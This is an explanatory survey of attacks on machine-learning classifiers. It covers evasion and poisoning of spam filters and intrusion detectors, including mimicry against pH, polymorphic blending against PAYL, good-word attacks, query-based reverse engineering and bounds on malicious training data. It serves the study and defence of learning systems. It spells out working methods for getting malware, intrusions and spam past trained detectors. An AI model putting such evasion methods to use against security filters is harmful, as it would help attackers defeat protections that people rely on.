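# Attacks on Machine-Learning Classifiers: How Vulnerabilities Were Found and Their Impact Measured

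## What an attack on a learner is and how its damage is counted

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how learning algorithms behave when some of their data come from someone who wants them to fail. Many early cases came from spam filtering, because spammers write their messages to get past filters. Attackers also try to evade detectors of network intrusions and malware (harmful software such as viruses). Since 2014, much of the research has been on deep neural networks that recognise images. The attackers in this literature are mostly researchers, who attack classifiers in the laboratory to find out where the algorithms fail and how badly.

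This report uses "attack" in the narrow sense of *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006), which reserves the word for attempts against the learner itself and calls a break-in to the computer that the learner protects an "intrusion". A virus that infects a laptop is an intrusion. If its author rewrites the virus so that it gets past a trained detector, that is also an attack on a learner.

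### From examples to errors

A learner is an algorithm that produces a model from examples, called training data. For a spam filter, the training data are emails already labelled as spam or legitimate. A program first turns each email into a row of numbers, called features. In the simplest scheme, each word in a fixed vocabulary has one feature, which is 1 if the word occurs in the email and 0 if it does not. The learner then produces a classifier, a model that takes the features of a new email and returns a class, either spam or legitimate.

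A linear classifier does this by adding up weights:

g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + w₀

Here xᵢ is the feature for word i, wᵢ is the weight that training gives that word, and w₀ is a constant. The filter blocks an email as spam if g(x) is zero or more and delivers it otherwise, so w₀ sets the threshold that the word weights must reach. Suppose "cheap" has a weight of 2, "pills" 1.5 and "meeting" −2, and the threshold is 3. In an email containing "cheap" and "pills", the weights add up to 3.5, so the filter blocks it. If the sender instead writes "che4p", which is not in the filter's vocabulary, the total drops to 1.5 and the filter delivers the email. Adding "meeting" to the original email has the same effect, and a human reader will understand the message either way.

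The harmful class is conventionally called positive, so a false positive is a legitimate email that the filter blocks, and a false negative is a spam email that it delivers. The false positive rate is the share of all legitimate emails that the filter blocks, and the false negative rate is the share of all spam that it delivers. Lowering the threshold catches more spam but also blocks more legitimate email. Most people would rather delete some spam by hand than lose a legitimate email, so designers of spam filters usually accept a fair number of false negatives to keep false positives rare.

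### The stationarity assumption

A filter's designer wants to know both error rates before putting it to work. The usual method is to hold back part of the labelled emails, train on the rest and count the errors on the part held back. Cross-validation repeats this several times with a different part each time. These methods depend on the stationarity assumption that the training data and the data the classifier receives in operation come from the same probability distribution. If this holds, a filter that labels 99 in 100 of the held-back emails correctly will do about as well on next month's mail.

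An adversary breaks the assumption on purpose. A spammer who rewords messages changes the operating data, and one who gets messages into the filter's training set changes the training data. Data also drift without anyone intending it, as when people start writing about new subjects, but an attacker's changes are worse because the attacker chooses them to cause harm. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) describe an attacker who tries to concentrate the inputs on the cases where errors harm the defender most. Suppose the filter's 1% of errors all fall on one style of message that was rare in the old mail. Once spammers discover that style, they can send nothing else, and the filter will miss all of it. The 99% figure was correct for the old mail, but it did not measure how many other messages the filter would get wrong or how hard they are to find.

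Spam filters that do about equally well on ordinary email can perform differently under attack. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017; first published in a journal in 2014) trained eight linear filters on 10,000 real emails and tested them on the next 10,000. The filters came from two learning algorithms, the support vector machine and logistic regression, each with vocabularies of 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words. The researchers measured how much spam each filter caught at false positive rates of up to 10%, and all eight did about equally well on unaltered mail. They then simulated a spammer who knows every weight and can insert or misspell a limited number of words in each email. Logistic regression with 20,000 words did best at every limit, which the ordinary test had given no reason to expect. All the spam got past every filter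 once the spammer could change enough words, somewhere between 30 and 50 depending on the filter. These are worst-case results, because few real spammers can read a filter's weights.

### Attack research and defence research

*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) divides research on the security of learning algorithms into two kinds. Attack research identifies vulnerabilities in learning algorithms and assesses the impact of the corresponding attacks on the targeted classifier. Defence research develops countermeasures, as well as learning algorithms that withstand known attacks.

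Eight papers are listed under attack research. The earliest, Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* (2005), gives an algorithm for reverse-engineering a classifier, in which the attacker searches the inputs the classifier accepts as harmless for the one that best serves the attack. Barreno and colleagues wrote two of the papers, in 2006 and 2010, and largely the same group wrote a third, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011). Cárdenas and Baras wrote in 2006 about how to evaluate classifiers meant for security applications. Laskov and Kloft proposed a framework for quantitative security analysis in 2009, and in 2012 they published a security analysis of an anomaly detector that keeps learning while it runs. The remaining paper is Kolcz and Teo's *Feature Weighting for Improved Classifier Robustness* (2009).

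Kolcz and Teo are also listed under defence research, with Dalvi and colleagues (on spam filters, 2004) and Rodrigues and colleagues (on biometric systems, 2009). Listing them twice is reasonable because a single paper can contain both kinds of work. Their paper is titled as a defence, but they also altered the content of spam emails to see how this affected a filter, and it is hard to see how else anyone could test a defence.

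### Influence, violation and specificity

The most widely used way of sorting the attacks themselves comes from the 2006 paper by Barreno and colleagues. It has three axes.

Influence concerns what the attacker can change. A "causative" attack alters the training data, while an "exploratory" attack works only with the inputs to a trained classifier. Biggio and Roli (2017) note in *Wild Patterns* that the two are better known as poisoning and evasion. Huang and colleagues describe each as a game in which the defender first chooses a learning algorithm. In the evasion game, the attacker then chooses a procedure for altering the data the classifier will be used on. In the poisoning game, the attacker also chooses a procedure for altering the training data, and so affects the classifier itself.

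The security violation is the kind of harm an attack causes. In an integrity violation, the system accepts harmful inputs as legitimate (false negatives). In an availability violation, it makes so many errors that it stops being useful. The 2006 paper counts both false negatives and false positives (blocked legitimate inputs) as part of an availability violation, while the 2010 paper describes denial of service as "usually via false positives". The broader definition is safer, because a filter that gets everything wrong is no more useful than one that blocks everything.

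An attack's specificity ranges from targeted, on one input or a few, to indiscriminate, on any input of a broad class. Some researchers who study deep networks instead call an attack targeted when the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, such as a stop sign labeled as a speed-limit sign. Biggio and Roli call that an error-specific attack and use "targeted" only to describe which inputs are attacked.

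The malicious-PDF detector that Biggio and colleagues work through in their 2014 chapter shows how the axes combine. In an evasion attack on integrity, the attacker submits variants of a malicious PDF to the detector, notes which ones it flags, infers which attributes matter, and redesigns the file without them. The attack is targeted if the attacker needs one particular exploit, and indiscriminate if any of several would do.

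In a poisoning attack on integrity, the attacker adds harmless PDFs with the features of malware to the training set. Because the files are harmless, they are labeled "benign", so the detector learns to associate those features with the benign class and later lets malware through. In a poisoning attack on availability, the attacker instead adds malware with the features of everyday documents, so the detector later flags everyday documents as malware. Nelson and colleagues used this second method against the SpamBayes spam filter, with emails in place of PDFs.

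Few evasion attacks target availability. Barreno and colleagues suspected in 2010 that an attacker who wants to paralyse a system but cannot influence its training will find easier ways than going through the classifier. They do sketch one such attack. If a system blocks every computer from which it detects an intrusion, an attacker can send intrusions that seem to come from a legitimate computer, and the system will block that computer.

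Huang and colleagues added privacy violations, in which the attacker extracts confidential information from the learner without reducing its accuracy. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current, broader taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to the OECD.AI Policy Navigator (2026), it covers the type of learning method and the stage of the system's life cycle, as well as the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

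### Counting the damage

A hypothetical spam filter is tested on 500 spam emails and 500 legitimate ones. It normally misses 25 of the spam emails and blocks none of the legitimate ones. Spammers then change at most ten words in each of their messages, and the filter misses 250, which raises its false negative rate from 5% to 50%. In a separate case, someone poisons the training data of the same filter. It still misses 25 spam emails but now blocks 300 legitimate ones.

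| | Spam missed | Legitimate emails blocked | False negative rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal operation | 25 | 0 | 5% | 0% | 97.5% |
| Edited spam | 250 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 75% |
| Poisoned filter | 25 | 300 | 5% | 60% | 67.5% |

The two attacks result in similar accuracy but affect the owner of the mailbox very differently. Edited spam is an integrity violation and a nuisance. The poisoned filter loses more than half of the owner's real mail, so the owner is likely to switch it off, which, as Huang and colleagues point out, may be what the spammer wanted. Accuracy also depends on the mix of mail. If the test set had 9,500 legitimate emails instead of 500, the edited spam would lower accuracy only from 99.75% to 97.5%, although the filter would still miss half the spam. Studies of attacks therefore tend to report the error rates separately.

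An error rate under attack means little without the attack budget, the most that the attacker may change. It can be a number of words, the size of a perturbation to an image, or a share of the training data. One way of measuring damage is to fix the budget and record the performance lost. In the example the loss is 45 percentage points of false negatives at a budget of ten words. For evasion, Biggio and Roli write the attacker's task as maximising the classifier's confidence in a wrong class, subject to

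d(x, x′) ≤ d_max

where x is the original input, x′ the altered one, d a measure of the distance between them and d_max the budget. Repeating the measurement at several budgets gives a security evaluation curve.

A researcher can instead look for the smallest budget that achieves the goal, which means minimising d(x, x′) subject to the condition that x′ gets a different label from x. Early researchers on deep networks used this form because they wanted to study how unstable the networks were. Biggio and Roli think it a poor model of an attacker. An attacker who may change ten words has no reason to stop at the sixth, when the email is barely under the threshold and the defender could catch it again by moving the threshold slightly.

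When only errors are counted, however, the two measurements contain much the same information. The share of spam emails with a smallest budget of ten words or less is the false negative rate at ten words. In the example, half the spam needs ten changes or fewer, so that rate is one half. But the true smallest budget is hard to establish. A search that finds a successful edit of ten words shows that ten changes are enough, but a better search might find an edit of four. A measured smallest budget can therefore make a classifier look more robust than it is, and so can a loss of performance measured with a weak attack.

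The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result. It suits targeted attacks best, because an attack on a single email hardly changes the overall error rates even when it works every time. The rate depends on which emails are counted. In the example, 25 of the 500 spam emails were getting through before the attack. If those 25 still get through, the spammers succeeded with 225 of the 475 emails that the filter used to catch, or 47%. Counting all 500 gives 250 that got through, or 50%.

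Sometimes an ordinary error rate is also an attack's success rate. In their 2014 journal article, Biggio and colleagues also examined a system that checks both a person's face and a fingerprint, with a threshold at which it accepted 90% of genuine users and one impostor in a thousand. The attacker's budget was one forged trait. An impostor with a perfect copy of a user's face got in 10% of the time, and one with a perfect copy of the fingerprint got in about 70% of the time, even though the other trait was still the impostor's own. The researchers simulated these forgeries by giving each impostor a genuine user's matching score for the copied trait, and they concede that assuming perfect copies may be too pessimistic.

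## 2002 to 2012: Getting spam and intrusions past trained filters

Some of the earliest detailed evasion attacks targeted intrusion detectors. Many of these are anomaly detectors, which learn from records of normal activity and raise an alarm when something differs too much from it. An attacker has to make an intrusion look normal to evade them.

### Intrusions disguised as normal activity

Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, tried this on pH, a detector that monitors system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file. In essence, pH records every run of six consecutive calls that a program makes in normal use. It later counts runs missing from this record and slows the program down as they accumulate. A hijacked mail program that writes to a file and then immediately starts listening for network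 connections would produce several unfamiliar runs.

The attacker in this study knows how pH works and can predict most of pH's record by looking at similar machines. The attacker can also take control of a program without making any system calls. Wagner and Soto think this is realistic for many break-ins, because pH can only detect what the attacker does after getting in.

The attack pads the harmful system calls with harmless ones until every run of six calls is familiar to pH. Harmless calls are easy to find because nearly every system call can be made in a way that changes nothing. For example, a request to open a file that does not exist has no effect, but pH counts the call whether or not it fails. One exception is the call that ends the program, which has no harmless version.

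Finding the right padding means searching for a call sequence that achieves the attacker's goal without raising an alarm. One finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a sequence one step at a time, can describe all the sequences that raise no alarm, and another can describe all those that achieve the goal, with any amount of padding. Standard methods can then find a sequence that both automata accept, if one exists. The search took less than a second.

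For the test, Wagner and Soto trained pH on two days of file downloads from an FTP server. They chose a published attack on that server, and pH detected it. Their first search found no way to disguise the attack, because three of its calls could not appear in any sequence that pH would accept. They then changed the attack to add an administrator account to the password file instead of opening a command shell for the intruder. The new version needed eight calls, and the program found a sequence of more than 130 calls that contained all eight and no runs unfamiliar to pH.

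This was one success with one attack on one server, so it doesn't show how often such attacks get through. Wagner and Soto also never built the disguised attack into a working program. They checked the sequence against pH's training data with a related, stricter detector. The result shows that a serious attack could fit within pH's record of normal behaviour, but not how much work a real intruder would need to do to carry one out.

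Detectors that monitor network traffic have a similar weakness. One detector, PAYL, records how often each of the 256 byte values occurs in normal packets of a given length, and flags packets whose frequencies differ too much from the average. Polymorphic attacks encrypt themselves differently each time so that they match no fixed pattern, but PAYL was good at catching them because encrypted code contains many bytes that are rare in web traffic.

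Fogla, Sharif and colleagues (2006), in *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*, gave such an attack the byte frequencies of normal traffic. The attacker controls a computer that already communicates with the target, and uses the traffic between the two to build an approximate copy of PAYL's profile. The attack program then replaces each byte of its code with one that is common in normal traffic, matching its most frequent bytes to the most frequent bytes in that traffic, and adds padding to correct the remaining differences. A short decoder sent with the attack reverses the substitution on arrival.

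The amount of padding depends on the most overused byte. If L is the length of the attack code after substitution, the shortest packet that matches the profile exactly has length

L′ = δL

where δ is the largest ratio, over all byte values, between a byte's frequency in the substituted code and its frequency in normal traffic. Suppose the letter "e" makes up 10% of a 200-byte piece of code but only 4% of normal traffic, and no other byte is more overused. Then δ is 2.5 and the packet must be 500 bytes long, so that the 20 occurrences of "e" make up 4% of it. Splitting the code over several packets leaves more room for padding in each.

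Fogla and colleagues trained PAYL on 14 days of their department's web traffic and gave the attacker traffic from a fifteenth day. Between 8 and 40 packets were enough for the attacker's profile to settle. They do not report a pass rate either, but they do report how many packets the attacker had to split the code over to stay under PAYL's alarm threshold. These are the numbers for the basic version of PAYL when each packet had its own substitution table:

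| PAYL's false positive rate | 418-byte packets | 730-byte packets | 1,460-byte packets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 17 | 5 | 3 |
| 1% | 12 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 5 | 2 | 1 |

Even a detector that flagged one normal packet in ten, too many false alarms to be useful in practice, missed an attack spread over a few large packets. Attacks from an existing tool that only added padding were much easier to detect. With 1,460-byte packets, they all scored at least 355, well above the threshold of about 243 that gives a false positive rate of 0.01%.

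A more detailed version of PAYL, which counts pairs of adjacent bytes, helped only a little. Finding a substitution that produces only normal pairs is a computationally hard problem in general, but an approximate solution was good enough for the attack. The pair counts also varied more in normal traffic, so the threshold had to be higher. Fogla and colleagues suggested counting bytes a secret, randomly chosen distance apart, so that the attacker would not know which statistics to match, but they had only preliminary results.

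### Adding words to spam

Evading a filter is easier for a spammer than for an intruder, because an email with extra words in it still works as an advertisement. In 2004 John Graham-Cumming gave a talk on beating spam filters that learn. He found that adding random dictionary words to a short spam email did not work, because a filter does not associate most of those words with legitimate mail. He then sent a filter thousands of copies with different random words, and used the copies that got through to identify words that helped. Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, thought this was too much effort for a single mailbox but might be worthwhile against a large group of people who share a filter.

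Wittel and Wu tested two free filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, the same year. They took one short spam email that both filters caught and added between 10 and 400 words to it, making 1,000 versions at each length. In one set the words came from a dictionary, and in the other they came from a list of common English words with typical spam words removed.

CRM114 caught every version, but SpamBayes, which can also label an email "unsure", did not. With 50 common words, SpamBayes was unsure about 984 of the 1,000 versions and called the other 16 spam. With 100 common words it called 943 legitimate, and with 200 it called all of them legitimate. Dictionary words also worked, although it took about 400 to get 858 versions through. This contradicts Graham-Cumming's result, and Wittel and Wu suggest that differences in training data or in how the filters compute scores may explain it. Training SpamBayes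 on the original email hardly helped, and all versions with 200 common words still got through.

It is unclear why CRM114 resisted. Common words raised its spam scores, perhaps because it had learned to associate some of the resulting word sequences with spam. The two filters were also trained differently, since CRM114 learned only from emails it had misclassified. The test used a single original email, so it cannot separate these explanations, and it does not show that CRM114 would withstand a spammer who chose words specifically to evade it.

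### Good word attacks

Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many words a spammer needs and how much it helps to be able to test emails on the filter. They attacked two kinds of filter. A naive Bayes filter estimates how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and treats the words as independent of each other. Each word then has the weight

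w = log( P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) )

so a word that occurs in 1% of spam and 4% of legitimate mail has a weight of about −1.4. A maximum entropy filter, another name for logistic regression, instead chooses all the weights together so that they separate the two classes as well as possible. Both are linear classifiers, and a "good word" is simply one with a negative weight.

Suppose an email scores 4 above the threshold and each good word subtracts 0.5. Eight good words bring it exactly to the threshold, where the filter still blocks it, and a ninth puts it 0.5 below. If each good word subtracted only 0.1, the spammer would need 41. The number of words the spammer must add therefore depends on how negative the weights are and whether the spammer can find the most negative ones.

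The filters learned from 500,000 emails that Hotmail users had labelled, and used almost 290,000 features. Lowd and Meek set both to block 10% of legitimate mail, a high figure that they attribute partly to users' labelling errors. On ordinary mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter. But its most negative weight, relative to the score of a typical blocked spam email, was almost five times as large as that of naive Bayes.

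In a passive attack, the spammer gets no feedback from the filter and has to guess which words to add. Random dictionary words made emails look more like spam, probably because spammers were already using them. Common English words did help, but it took between 845 and 2,110 of them to get half of the blocked spam through. The most effective words were those much more frequent in ordinary English than in a public archive of spam. With these, the number fell to between 112 and 257 for naive Bayes and between 149 and 735 for maximum entropy, depending on the source of the English text. Reuters news articles gave the best list against naive Bayes but the worst against maximum entropy, so a spammer who did not know the type of filter could not be sure of choosing the best list.

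In an active attack, the spammer can send test emails to find out which ones the filter blocks. The spammer starts with a legitimate email that gets through and changes it one word at a time, first removing its original words and then adding words from a spam email, until the filter blocks it. The email is now only just over the threshold, and the spammer tests each dictionary word by adding it to this email. Any word that gets the email through is a good word.

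This finds good words but not necessarily the best ones, so a longer version of the attack tests them against bad words. If the spammer adds both a bad word and a good word to the borderline email and it still gets through, the good word must outweigh the bad one. Repeating this with different bad words narrows the list to the strongest good words.

The number of added words that got half of the blocked spam through, with the average number of test emails, was as follows:

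| Attack | Naive Bayes: words | Naive Bayes: test emails | Maximum entropy: words | Maximum entropy: test emails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best passive list | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Active, first good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Active, best good words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

The maximum entropy filter did better than naive Bayes on ordinary mail but was easier to beat once the spammer could test it. Lowd and Meek trained another maximum entropy filter with a heavier penalty on large weights. Attacks on this filter needed 60% to 100% more words, but it was still easier to beat than naive Bayes.

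60,000 test emails are few for a spammer who wants to get 10 million emails past a large provider's filter, but far too many for one targeting a filter that protects 1,000 accounts. Random errors in the filter's answers would not hinder the spammer much, because the spammer could repeat each test and take the majority answer.

Retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. They took 5,000 recent emails, added words from a list of 1,000 good words to each spam email until it got through, and then added all the emails to the training data with extra weight. They tested the filters on another 5,000 emails. Before retraining, the list of best good words had cut the amount of spam blocked by naive Bayes by 87%, and the amount blocked by maximum entropy by 99.9%. After retraining, both filters blocked disguised spam about as well as they had blocked ordinary spam before the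 attack.

This test favored the defender. The disguised emails in the test used the same word list as those in the new training data, the researchers chose the extra weight that gave the best results on test data, and the spammer could not look for new words after the retraining. Retraining therefore works if the filter's owner can do it faster than spammers can find new lists, which Lowd and Meek say they assume and hope is the case. Retraining also uses emails that spammers wrote, which gives them a way to influence the filter.

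Spammers can replace words instead of adding them. *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters*, by Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues, describes a program that swaps suspicious words for synonyms with lower spam scores. This avoids adding a block of unrelated text that could give the email away. They tested the program on 100 spam emails from May 2007. The number that got past the filter DSPAM rose from 25 to 56 with the most aggressive setting, which also disguised some words by changing a letter. The rise was smaller for SpamAssassin (25 to 32) and Gmail (15 to 23). SpamAssassin also checks emails for links to known spam sites, and a single link could be enough to block an email regardless of its wording.

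### A game between filter and spammer

A filter's owner might do better by working out what spammers will do and preparing for it. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats this as a game between a naive Bayes filter and a spammer. In the experiments, the filter's side gains 1 point for each email it labels correctly, loses 1 for each spam email it lets through, and loses 10, 100 or 1,000 for each legitimate email it blocks. The spammer gains 20 points for each spam email that gets through and loses points for every change, for example 1 point per added word.

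In the game, the filter first learns from unaltered mail. For each email that it would block, the spammer then finds the set of changes that gets it through with the least effort, and makes them if the gain outweighs the effort. Finding these changes is in general a version of the knapsack problem, which involves choosing items of different weights and values and is hard to solve exactly. Dalvi and colleagues approximate the solution as closely as they like by rounding the scores. If every word takes the same effort to add, the spammer can start with the good words that help most.

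In the third step the filter's side takes the spammer's strategy into account. The ordinary filter asks how likely a spammer is to write an email x′. The adjusted filter also counts every other email that the spammer would have turned into x′:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over all x with A(x) = x′

Here A(x) is the email the spammer sends after starting with x. If the ordinary filter would block x′ and the spammer could easily disguise it, x′ is not counted, because the spammer would have changed it. An email that is just under the threshold and contains several of the best good words now looks suspicious, because disguised spam would look like that.

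The main tests used Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate emails from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam emails that the list received. With the penalty for blocking a legitimate email set at 10, the errors were:

| Spammer's changes | Ordinary filter: spam missed | Ordinary filter: legitimate blocked | Adjusted filter: spam missed | Adjusted filter: legitimate blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
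| None | 94 | 2 | – | – |
| Up to 20 added words | 481 | 2 | 93 | 0 |
| Up to 200 added characters | 477 | 2 | 94 | 0 |
| Up to 20 synonyms | 408 | 2 | 164 | 1 |

Adding twenty words got all the spam past the ordinary filter. Under attack, the adjusted filter did slightly better than the ordinary one had done without an attack. It blocked fewer legitimate emails because it was designed on the assumption that a spammer would disguise certain emails before sending them.

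These results depend on each side knowing the other's costs, and on the spammer knowing the filter's weights exactly and believing that the filter has not been adjusted. The adjusted filter was tested against the attack it was designed to counter, so the table shows the most such a defence could achieve, not how it would do against a spammer who knew about it.

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for several rounds. In each round, the spammer learned a new naive Bayes model from the filter's latest answers. The adjusted filter kept its advantage over the ordinary one, but the spammer's and filter's strategies never stabilized. Once spammers used a set of good words, those words appeared in so much spam that they no longer indicated legitimate mail. Spammers then dropped them, and in the next round the words indicated legitimate mail again.

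### How hard it is to find the cheapest disguise

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, criticise the game's assumption of perfect knowledge and ask how many test queries an attacker would need to do nearly as well without it. The attacker starts with one input that the classifier blocks and one that it accepts, can submit any other input to find out its label, and has a cost function a(x) that gives the cost of using input x. In a linear cost function,

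a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

where xᵃ is the input the attacker would ideally use, such as the most persuasive version of an advertisement, and aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. Removing the product's name would have a high cost. If every aᵢ is 1 and the features are words, the cost is the number of words changed.

The minimal adversarial cost (MAC) is the lowest cost of any input that the classifier accepts:

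MAC(c, a) = min a(x), over all x with c(x) = 0

where c(x) = 0 means that classifier c labels x harmless. Lowd and Meek call the task of finding an accepted input with this cost adversarial classifier reverse engineering, or ACRE. A class of classifiers is ACRE learnable for a given class of cost functions if some algorithm always finds such an input with a polynomial number of queries. In other words, the number of queries grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features and of the lengths of the descriptions of the classifier and of the two starting inputs. If the algorithm only guarantees a cost of at most k times the minimum, the class is ACRE k-learnable.

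For a linear classifier whose features can take any value, the attacker can get as close to the minimum as desired. The attacker first changes the blocked input into the accepted one, one feature at a time, until the label changes. The attacker then searches along the last feature changed to find a point close to the boundary, and steps back a known distance from it. From there, the attacker does a line search on each of the other features, changing that feature alone until the label changes again.

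The attacker can calculate a feature's weight from how far it must change to cross the boundary. If the score has to change by 1, a feature that must change by 0.5 has a weight of 2, and one that must change by 4 has a weight of 0.25. With linear costs, the lowest-cost evasion changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost, since changing any other feature moves the score less for the same cost. The attacker finds this feature and changes it in the ideal input just enough to cross the boundary.

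Line searches do not work for features that are only 0 or 1, such as whether a word is present. Lowd and Meek prove that it can be computationally hard even to find out whether a given word can ever affect the label. Their algorithm is still guaranteed to find an email that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes. It starts with the accepted email and treats every difference from the ideal spam email as a change. It undoes any change the email does not need to get through, replaces two changes with one wherever the email still gets through, and stops when neither step is possible. If there were a solution with fewer than half as many changes, at least one of its changes would lower the spam score by more than two of the current ones combined, and the algorithm could still make that replacement.

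On the Hotmail filters the algorithm did better than this guarantee. The spammer could use 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 most common English words in the training data, or 1,000 random English words. Each combination of filter and word list had 1,000 runs:

| Word list | Filter | Median words changed | Median cost relative to minimum | Median queries | Most queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
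| Dictionary | Naive Bayes | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Dictionary | Maximum entropy | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Common | Naive Bayes | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Common | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Random | Naive Bayes | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Random | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

No solution changed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of words. These figures exclude runs in which the search could not start because swapping words in the email's body did not change the label in a way the algorithm could use. This happened in 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek expect that a spammer could usually avoid this by starting with a different pair of emails.

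With the shorter word lists, the spammer needed far fewer queries and only slightly more changes to the email. Against the maximum entropy filter, the 1,000 common words required two more changes than the full dictionary but less than a tenth of the queries. Disguising one email still took thousands of queries, which is a lot compared with a good word attack, whose list works for many emails. Lowd and Meek designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse, and they say that knowledge of spam could reduce the number of queries considerably.

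### Evasion without copying the classifier

Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, extends the study of evasion from linear classifiers, which have flat boundaries, to convex-inducing classifiers, whose boundaries can curve. A classifier is convex-inducing if either the inputs it blocks or the inputs it accepts form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. An evasion is near-optimal if its cost is at most 1 + ε times the minimal adversarial cost, where ε is a margin that the attacker chooses.

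This can take few queries if the blocked region is convex and contains the attacker's ideal input, and if changes to that input are measured by the total amount by which the n features change. The inputs within a total change of C form a diamond-shaped body with 2n corners, each of which changes a single feature up or down by C. The attacker needs to query only these corners. If the classifier accepts one, the attacker has an evasion with a total change of C. If it blocks all of them, it also blocks everything between them, because the blocked region is convex, so any evasion requires a total change greater than C.

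The attacker can therefore test one cost at a time and narrow down the range in which the minimum lies. If the range starts at C₋ and ends at C₊, the number of queries is at most about

2n · log₂( log(C₊/C₋) / log(1 + ε) )

With 1,000 features, a minimum between 1 and 1,000, and a margin of 10%, this takes seven rounds of 2,000 queries, or 14,000 in all. Nelson proves a theorem about K-step MultiLineSearch, which searches along many lines, and also proves lower bounds for the problem. The argument from corners does not work if only the accepted region is convex, as with a detector that accepts everything close enough to average traffic. The classifier may then block every corner and still accept something between them, so the attacker needs a different method.

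Copying the whole boundary exactly can take far more queries than finding a near-optimal evasion. If the blocked region is itself a diamond of this kind, it has 2ⁿ flat faces, one for each combination of increases and decreases. The boundary could bulge out slightly over any face without affecting the others, and the region would still be convex. An exact copy would therefore require checking every face, which takes more than a million queries with 20 features. Finding a near-optimal evasion takes only 40 queries per round, because small bulges hardly affect how much the attacker must change the features. Later attackers trained surrogate models as approximate copies, which this search does not need.

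## 2006 to 2012: Corrupting the training data of spam filters and anomaly detectors

Spam and network traffic change, so filters and detectors need regular retraining, often on recent data that attackers can poison. About twenty years before researchers poisoned a popular spam filter, theorists had worked out how much harm bad training examples can do.

### How many bad examples a learner can withstand

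Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1988, journal version 1993), consider a learner that asks for examples of each class. With probability 1 − β it receives a genuine example, and with probability β it receives anything an adversary chooses. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the correct classifier, the distribution of the data and the learner's internal state. Kearns and Li prove that no learner can guarantee an error rate below ε on both classes if

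β ≥ ε / (1 + ε)

To keep the error rate below 5%, malicious examples must make up less than 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%, of the training data. By the paper's own summary, 90% accuracy requires less than about 10% bad examples.

The proof sets up two situations that look identical to the learner. Put in terms of email, lottery offers are spam and work memos are legitimate in both. In situation A, newsletters are spam and receipts are legitimate, and in situation B it is the other way round. Whichever of the two is spam makes up 5% of all spam, and the other makes up 5% of all legitimate mail. The adversary's false examples always give newsletters or receipts the wrong label. If 4.76% of the examples are false, those labelled spam have this mix:

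| Examples labelled spam | Situation A | Situation B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lottery offers | 90.48% | 90.48% |
| Newsletters | 4.76% (genuine) | 4.76% (false) |
| Receipts | 4.76% (false) | 4.76% (genuine) |

The examples labelled legitimate also match. Collecting more examples does not help, because they arrive in the same proportions in both situations. A learner that decides newsletters are spam will block 5% of legitimate mail in situation B, and one that decides they are legitimate will let through 5% of the spam in situation A. An adversary who controls a larger share of the examples can do the same by supplying genuine examples part of the time.

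This is a worst case, since Kearns and Li also choose what mail people receive in their proof. An attacker who supplies 5% of a real filter's examples might do less harm than this, or much more if the learning algorithm handles false examples badly. Kearns and Li also show that learners can tolerate some false examples when there is a finite number of possible classifiers and one of them is always right on genuine data. Given enough examples, a learner that picks the classifier that disagrees with the fewest training labels will very probably get its error below ε as long as β is under ε/4.

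Finding that classifier can take an impractical amount of computing, and it also takes a great many examples when the share of malicious examples is close to the limit. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that this strategy can need a number of examples that grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between ε/(1+ε) and the actual share of malicious examples, so halving the gap quadruples the number. Random labelling mistakes are far less harmful, and for some kinds of classifier a learner can tolerate any rate of them below one half.

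### Misleading a learner with genuine worms

Some of the first poisoning attacks on practical systems targeted programs that generate signatures for worms. A worm is malware that copies itself from computer to computer, and a signature is a pattern that a filter uses to block it. One such program, Polygraph, compares samples of worm traffic with samples of normal traffic. In its simplest version, the signature lists every byte string that all the worm samples share, and the filter blocks any traffic that contains all of those strings. This works even if the worm disguises most of its code, because the worm must still contain certain strings to exploit the program it attacks.

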